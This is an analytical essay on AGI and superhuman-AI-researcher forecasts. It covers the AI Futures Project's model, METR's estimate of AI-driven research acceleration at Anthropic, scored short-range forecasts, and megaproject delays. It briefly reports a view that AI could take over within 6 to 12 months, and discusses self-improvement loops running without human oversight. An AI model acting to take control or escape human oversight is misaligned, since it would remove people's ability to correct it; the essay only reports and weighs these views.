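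In each simulated step, human researchers and AI systems write code, which lets them run experiments on computers set aside for that work. Their research taste determines how much they learn from each experiment. The results improve the software. Better software and more training computation together produce more capable AI, which then does a larger share of the coding and, later, of choosing the experiments. The forecaster supplies how fast computing power and the human workforce grow, how hard new ideas are to find, and how much effective compute is needed before AI can take over each kind of work.

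A much simpler model shows when this loop speeds up. Let *S* be software efficiency and *R* the research effort, and suppose the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *R* × *S*^(−β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to *S*. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, *R* grows only as the square root of *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(½−β). Each improvement brings the next one sooner if β is below ½, but if β is above ½, progress slows unless companies add chips or the AI researchers get better at choosing experiments.

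The full model also needs an estimate of the effective compute at which the loop starts. This is the level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, a system that a company would keep rather than its human programmers. The AI Futures Project first set this level from METR's time horizons. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered that method seriously flawed, because nobody knew the right horizon and people disagreed about whether the trend would speed up. They added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

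Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder level, and a doubling time of five months for the excess. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for that level is May 2028.

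The forecast date depends on how far one trusts programmers' own reports of their uplift from AI. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 on average. Lifland and colleagues calculate from such surveys that uplift doubles about every 3.5 months, after allowing for one unusually strong model. Using those two numbers would put the arrival of an Automated Coder in January 2027, sixteen months earlier than Kokotajlo's date. An earlier METR study of programmers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it.

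The third anchor is an estimate of how much the leading company would earn when it had an Automated Coder, assuming that revenue rises exponentially with capability. The revenue data are good, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the forecast depends on which company's growth rate it uses. If the Automated Coder level were ten times today's revenue, it would be a year away at Anthropic's rate and almost two years away at OpenAI's.

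The three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because the same person chose the critical horizon, uplift and revenue, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The group revised its forecasts three times during the year. The first two concerned the Automated Coder, and its median dates were as follows.

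| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first revision. METR's new suite and three new models made the trend look faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

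We can compare the two changes with a plain extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Three work-years are 12.3 doublings away, which takes 68 months at 5.5 months each. The shorter doubling time alone reduces this to 49 months, and lowering the requirement to one work-year reduces it further to 43. Most of the shift therefore came from the measured trend, but a noticeable part came from one forecaster's impression of one AI model. The 43 months would end in September 2029, over a year after Kokotajlo's new median of mid-2028, so the forecasting model's earlier date relied on the trend speeding up.

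In August the dates moved less. The new anchors roughly agreed with the old one, and the group also made the simulation more realistic by including the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software. The forecasters remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

The third revision was much larger. In the November update, every author said that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, which implies an Automated Coder by the end of that year at the latest. Lifland's median for that easier milestone had moved at least two years earlier in under three months, mainly because of one report about one company.

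### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

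METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

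It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues combined this with the overall speed-up of 1.9x to estimate that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7x. A speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72. Treating the contributions as multipliers gives almost the same answer, since 1.9^0.8 is 1.67. Any uncertainty in the overall speed-up carries over to AI's part. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, AI's part would be about 1.2, and if it were 3, AI's part would be 2.6.

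Speeding up progress by 1.7x requires speeding up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a doubling of the pace of progress as the example. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The overall rate of progress is the sum of two growth rates, *s* for software and *c* for training computation. If AI speeds up only the software, doubling the overall rate requires software to grow at 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*s* + *c*. When *c* is between half of *s* and equal to it, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

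Better software also requires experiments. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, multiplying labour by four only doubles research output. Multiplying output by 2 to 3 therefore requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. At that level, each researcher does ten days of work in one, which hiring more people could hardly achieve. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

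The AI Futures Project had not expected such a result. Its August forecasts included distributions for the speed-up due to AI in November 2026, and even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of 1.7x or more. The result could be chance, but it is also a reason to doubt the model. The group looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusions.

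### Six routes to a 2027 date

To forecast the arrival of a SAR, Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
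| Extend the rising amount of uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. The ECI method gives December if the staff's uplift reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, and the group infers from this that a SAR would arrive during 2027.

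Filtering means running the model many times with different parameters and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AI usually had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026 and needed only a little more progress to become a SAR, which is why the date is as early as February 2027. The result is fragile, since fewer than one run in 25 passed the filter even with Kokotajlo's fast parameters, and those runs come from an untested part of the model. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

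The similarity of the six dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods rely heavily on internal data and staff reports from Anthropic, and an error there would shift several of the dates together. Some of the methods are also biased towards late dates, because extrapolating uplift and automation levels leaves out the further acceleration that automated research would cause.

The group also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. This requires a very short gap after SAR. If a forecaster gives SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then SAR must lead to TED-AI by that date in two-thirds of the cases where SAR itself arrives in time. Tadepalli's doubts about the step from SAR to TED-AI therefore apply directly to this forecast.

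### Why the evidence from Anthropic may not be enough

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check much of the most important evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclosed which findings depended on redacted material, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic changed the conclusions. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

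When METR included models from all companies, the speed-up was 1.4x instead of 1.9x. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If 1.4x were the right figure and AI caused 80% of the excess, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.3x. That is at the top of the range of 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

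Mowshowitz also notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos came out, with no lasting change in speed. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The public comparison leaves out other developers' unreleased models, so the 1.4x figure could be too low for companies that hold back their best systems.

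AI's share of the speed-up is also hard to establish. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation as a major cause, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for *experiments*. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling experiment computing relative to the old trend raises research output by about 40%. A company that gets this increase by moving computers from other work will eventually run out of computers to move, whereas more capable AI can strengthen the feedback loop.

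Staff surveys don't settle the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the staff survey evidence unconvincing. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Code output is no better a measure. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a personal analysis that producing many times more code does not make research that many times faster. When code is easy to produce, programmers write code that is less valuable, and other work soon becomes the bottleneck. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous could at most double the pace of research. The staff's figure of 12 is close to Cotra's 10, but people may misjudge their own speed by enough that the match is a coincidence.

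Anthropic's own statements give some independent support. Its rules on catastrophic risk set a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled progress, and Cotra reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A company about to sell shares might want to seem fast, but such a disclosure also burdens the company by bringing its own safety rules into force.

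The acceleration may be narrower than the single index implies. Epoch AI analyzed several capability measures and found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. AI research includes much work of this kind, but it also involves choosing directions that may not produce results for a year. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but those tasks also had checkable answers. Results were much worse on METR's open-ended task of designing evaluations. A forecast of SAR in 2027 depends heavily on which of these two kinds of task is closer to a leading researcher's work.

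Even a very capable automated researcher would need chips for its experiments, and the same chips are needed for training, for serving paying customers and for running the AI researchers themselves. A new idea also has its full effect only after a training run, which may take months. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. If better software can't make up for slow growth in computing power, the loop will run only as fast as companies can add chips and build data centres, which involves physical work with its own delays.

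## Why do forecasts disagree, and which have done best so far?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Six months earlier, the experts on the LEAP panel had given 2050 as their median date for AI that outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation. Before concluding that the two groups are 23 years apart, a reader should ask:

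- Do both forecasts date the same milestone?
- Do they assume the same conditions?
- How do the whole distributions compare, as well as the medians?
- When did each group make its forecast?
- Did the two groups use the same evidence?

### 2027 against 2050

The milestones are quite different. A SAR only has to do AI research, and it counts as soon as it exists inside a company. The panel's AGI has to be able to do every desk job, be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and convince over half the panel. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so a typical median for the group is around the start of 2028. TED-AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI, but its developer might not sell it at once, and the panel might be slow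 to agree. Allowing three years for those delays still leaves nearly twenty years of the gap.

Accounting for the forecasts' assumptions doesn't help to close the gap between them. The panel's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median moves to about 2057, if we interpolate between the panel's 50% point (2050) and 75% point (2065). The AI Futures Project's dates would also move later without the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

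The full distributions are also far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, about thirteen years away, or 25% if AGI comes this century. The least confident AI Futures author gave TED-AI more than a 20% chance of arriving within about thirteen months.

Some of the difference comes from when the groups answered. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had given median estimates of about one year (Kokotajlo) and two years (Lifland) from that step to superintelligence. Adding these medians gives approximate superintelligence dates of mid-2029 and mid-2032. Comparing only the spring forecasts therefore still leaves a gap of roughly 18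 to 21 years between the groups.

Both groups had much the same evidence in the spring. The panel couldn't have seen METR's assessment of Anthropic, which did most to change the November forecasts, but it did have METR's time horizons. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, a doubling every seven months, but didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling time of nearly three years from 2027 on. (Medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's view, so this is only suggestive.) The AI Futures Project expected the same trend to continue or speed up. Most of the 23-year gap therefore reflects real disagreement about whether the trend will last and what it leads to.

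### The main forecasts as of December 2026

Some well-known forecasters give a range of judgements instead of a median. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but that a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s was still a real possibility. Mowshowitz puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that the crowd on Metaculus forecasts "strong" AGI in November 2033.

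| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | no substantial deliberate slowdown | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | something close to a SAR | nobody slows AI down | likely by end of 2028 |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | superintelligence | none reported | by 2030 |
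| Wiblin | July 2026 | fully automated AI research | current trends continue | plausible in 2028 |
| Metaculus users | early 2026 | "strong" AGI | the question's own tests | Nov 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | AI better than professionals at all non-physical jobs | arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | the same | arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | Oct 2023 | high-level machine intelligence | science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
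| AI researchers | Oct 2023 | full automation of labour | none | 2116 |

The November entries may make opinion look more uniform than it is, because people are more likely to publish a new forecast when something has changed their minds, as METR's report had just done. The panel and the surveys also include people who don't usually publish forecasts, but nobody has asked them since the report came out.

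### Whether current methods are enough

Developers build today's leading models by training very large neural networks on text and then letting them practise tasks with checkable answers. Some researchers expect scaling up this approach, with modest improvements, to produce AGI. Their main argument, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that performance has improved predictably as computation and data have grown by several orders of magnitude. Critics such as Turing Award winner Yann LeCun think that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, and that AGI will therefore need a different design. Developers may also run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how well artificial data can replace it.

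During 2025 the evidence seemed to favour the critics. Metaculus users moved their forecast from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours explains that training on maths and code had not made models good at booking a flight or organising an event. More than two-thirds of the gain from the new "reasoning" models seemed to come from running them for longer on each question, which costs money every time.

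Then coding agents suddenly became good enough to handle large projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had achieved this by using more data and computation, without solving supposed obstacles such as models' inability to keep learning on the job. He also partly withdrew his earlier worry about cost, because an analysis of METR's tasks found that AI still cost about 3% as much as a person, even on longer tasks.

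The critics have stronger evidence on messy work, where goals are vague and results take months to appear. Wiblin describes a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500. By July 2026 the best models were finishing with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

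These results show clear progress from a very low level. We would most like to know whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on clean work or falling further behind, but Wiblin has found no test that can measure this. Current methods could be enough if practice on checkable tasks also improves judgement elsewhere. Otherwise, AI may become superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at management.

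### How fast capability spreads

Forecasters can agree about the technology and still disagree by decades about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Experts asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, forecast growth of around 4%. Over 24 years, 2.5% growth makes an economy 1.8 times as large, and 4% makes it 2.6 times as large. That difference is big, but far smaller than the upheaval in *AI 2027*. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable it would become.

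People who expect slow change point to regulation, legal liability, public opposition, and the time it takes to build robots and factories. They also doubt users' reports of how much AI helps. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

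The opposing argument is that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to each workplace, and that companies and countries slow to adopt it would lose out to competitors. Today's economic statistics can't settle the matter, because small effects now could still be followed by large ones later, as happened with electricity.

### How sharply AI research speeds up

Researchers call the period of rapid improvement after human-level AI "takeoff", but measure it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If AI took two years to go from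 human level to superintelligence, takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but may or may not be slow by Christiano's, depending on how much the economy had already grown.

The case for a gentle takeoff is that researchers have become far more productive before without AI progress speeding up much. Wiblin quotes a researcher who says some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon. Yet the pace of AI progress stayed roughly constant over that decade, because the remaining problems got harder. Anthropic's research staff also grew from tens to thousands without a radical change in speed. If chips are the main constraint, replacing all of those people with AI might only double the pace of research, though Wiblin thinks the pace could also increase by a factor of 10 or 20.

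Events since then have weakened part of this case. In July, Wiblin attributed the jump in Anthropic's scores with Claude Mythos to the model's unusual size, since progress afterwards seemed to return to its old rate. He added that another speed-up would be a big deal. METR's November assessment, which included unreleased models, put progress at about twice the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano, long associated with the gradual view, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. But we would see progress double early on whether the loop keeps accelerating or later stalls for lack of chips.

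### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to change the world gradually, because people and organisations have to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warn against adopting their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. Their argument is about how inventions come to have effects, so the quality of a single model neither confirms nor refutes it.

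In 2026 Narayanan applied the argument to AI research, in response to a chart from Anthropic on the share of its research that AI now does. He argues that researchers can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the whole process. Even an automated process may not speed up progress, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

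His main precedent is software. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and gets similar ideas. He expects people to hand over any task they can specify and keep the vaguer work in between. That would leave a human bottleneck, so he predicts no sudden jump even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs.

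METR's assessment is the most direct reply, because it measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of how much code the company's staff produced. A sceptic can answer that the measure combines benchmarks, whose tasks somebody has already specified. Naam offers some support for that answer, finding that the task lengths implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google report for real work at 80% success.

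The human bottleneck is a weaker argument against AGI, since an AI that could do most valuable work would have to handle much of the vague work too. Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome its present limits in creativity and judgement. He wants people to stay involved so that they keep control, and he would regulate self-improvement loops that run without them. A company in a race might remove the people anyway. I don't think the argument rules out an early SAR, but it gives good reasons to expect the wider economy to change later than the laboratories.

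### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, but forecasters have also predicted nearer events. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
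| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |

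AI experts predicted slower progress than occurred, though they were closer than superforecasters and the public. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. Three of his own formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and two were much too slow. He blames the two misses partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

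Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. Forecasters also sometimes overestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, was 88%. The actual best score was 81%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, since only one of its five settled predictions came true. The correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a tiny sample, and the site collects the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold. Both records can be right if famous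 people's boldest predictions are too early and the median forecasts of large groups are too late.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by estimating the speed of real progress as a percentage of the speed the scenario described. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. By August the group's range was 70–90%, according to Todd.

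The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had overestimated it at the start. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

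In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo got somewhat later dates when they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

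A pace below 100% doesn't mean the authors' actual forecasts failed. Astral Codex Ten described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028. If events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 happened at the end of 2028, progress would have run at about 73% of the scenario's pace, very close to the July grade.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world would have been about five months behind the scenario by November. But Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up matters more for what happens next than a benchmark score or a company's revenue, but the estimate of it is also much less certain.

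### From short-range scores to AGI dates

A good record on short-range forecasts supports a view of AGI timelines only where rival views made different predictions. Suppose a reader considers a fast view and a slow view of AI progress equally likely. If the fast view gave some benchmark result a 60% chance and the slow view gave it 20%, seeing the result should raise the reader's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 75%. But many sceptics expect benchmark scores to rise quickly while practical work lags behind. If the slow view also gave the result a 60% chance, the reader's confidence should stay at 50%. This may help explain why Epoch AI found little difference in accuracy on 2025 benchmarks between people who expect AGI early and those who expect it late.

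The errors in Todd's table are also correlated. Better models raise many scores at once, so several forecasts that underestimated progress may reflect a single mistake about its general rate. Eighteen months is a short period, and a group that underestimated progress during a boom could overestimate it in the next slump.

Mathematics is the best example of a benchmark result that did carry over to real work. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to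 Todd. This should make us less confident that other gaps between tests and real work will last for decades. Still, nobody can check a business strategy the way a mathematician can check a proof.

Short-range results are therefore most useful for testing the steps in an argument. They are strong evidence against forecasts that assumed progress would soon slow, but they provide much less evidence about how capable AI must be to do a whole job. Many early forecasts differ from late ones on that step.

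### Dates that stay 20 years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AGI would arrive and found that people tended to expect it in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues caution that the data are limited, but the pattern is a fair reason to be suspicious of any forecast of "about 20 years".

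The predicted distance to AGI has shrunk from one survey to the next, whereas it would have stayed constant if dates were still receding in this way. The surveys of AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. On Metaculus the distance fell from about 50 years in 2020 to under eight in early 2026. Of these forecasts, the LEAP experts' date of 2050, 24 years away, best fits the old pattern.

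Recent forecasts have sometimes moved later too, as the Metaculus users' forecast did in 2025. Some of this is reasonable, since a median should move later when time passes without AGI. The delay becomes suspicious when a forecaster keeps postponing the date and never names anything that would count against the underlying view. The SAR forecast is better in this respect, because we will know by the end of 2027 whether it came true.

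### Forecasts that influence the outcome

Forecasts of AGI can affect when it arrives. An early date attracts money and talented people, which may bring AGI closer, and a late date may do the reverse. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

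Investment in AI is weaker evidence for early AGI than it seems. Technology companies are spending perhaps $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, by Wiblin's estimate, which suggests that they expect rapid progress. But each may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind the others. Some of these companies also forecast the earliest arrival dates for AGI, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence.

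Investors' expectations may matter most between 2028 and 2032. Until then, AI companies can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses. 80,000 Hours argues that by about 2032 there will be little left to take, and that a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. Investors may pay for such a model if they think AGI is two years away, but they may refuse if they think it is twenty years away, and progress would then slow.

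An alarming forecast can also delay the event it predicts. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause when they published their 2027 date, and over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for the means to manage the speed of development. If governments or companies did pause, a SAR might not arrive in 2027, but the forecast would not have been wrong, because it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A partial slowdown would make the forecast harder to score, since people would have to agree on whether the slowdown was substantial.

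## What happens to projects that take decades if AGI arrives first?

If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, it will come before almost any large project started today is finished, even an ordinary dam. If it arrives around 2050, a dam started today will have been running for years, but a city on Mars may still be unfinished. A more precise answer requires a realistic completion date for the project, which is usually later than the one its promoters give, and an estimate of how much AGI would speed up the remaining work.

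### How late large projects run

About one megaproject in ten finishes on schedule, according to Bent Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014). He defines megaprojects as complex ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more.

Some of the best data is on dams. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that a large dam takes 8.6 years to build on average, so one approved at the end of 2026 would open in mid-2035. Eight in ten finish late. The median delay is 27% of the planned time, but a few extremely late dams raise the mean to 44%. Planners don't seem to learn from these delays. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives nearly the same figures and finds no change in 60 years. Only nuclear power projects had significantly longer delays than dams, while roads,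 tunnels, wind farms and solar farms all had significantly shorter ones.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* that solar farms do much better than nuclear plants because builders can repeat one standard unit, the solar cell, while most nuclear plants are one-off designs. The mean cost overrun was 1% for solar farms, 60% for aerospace projects and 120% for nuclear plants.

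The worst cases differ even more than the averages. Among the projects in each group that went over budget, the chance that cost exceeds budget by a factor of *x* falls roughly as *x*^(−α). For the most modular types α was 2.63, and for all the others it was 0.97. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of past projects can't be used to predict the next one. These figures are about cost, but cost overruns and delays tend to occur together. In Flyvbjerg's earlier work, each extra year of construction was associated with about 4.6 percentage points of additional cost overrun.

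The slowest of the 23 project types in the 2026 data took only 14 years on average from the final decision to invest. An undertaking that lasts for decades is therefore usually a chain of projects, each of which needs the results of the one before, so an early delay postpones everything after it. Settling Mars, for example, requires a working rocket, refuelling in orbit, a safe landing, a power supply, habitats and finally local industry.

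### SpaceX's dates for Mars and the Moon

In June 2016 Elon Musk planned to send an uncrewed capsule to Mars in 2018 and regular cargo flights from 2020 (Fortune, 2016). Eight months later SpaceX moved the first flight to 2020 (Morris, 2017, *SpaceX Pushes Target Date for First Mars Mission to 2020*). In September 2017 Musk announced a larger rocket that would carry cargo in 2022 and people in 2024, according to the chronology in mceglowski's *Musk on Mars*. In 2020 he was confident of landing people by the end of 2026. By early 2025 the plan was an uncrewed mission in 2026 and a crewed one in 2028, and Scientific American's *We’re Not Going to Mars Anytime Soon* predicted that neither would happen.

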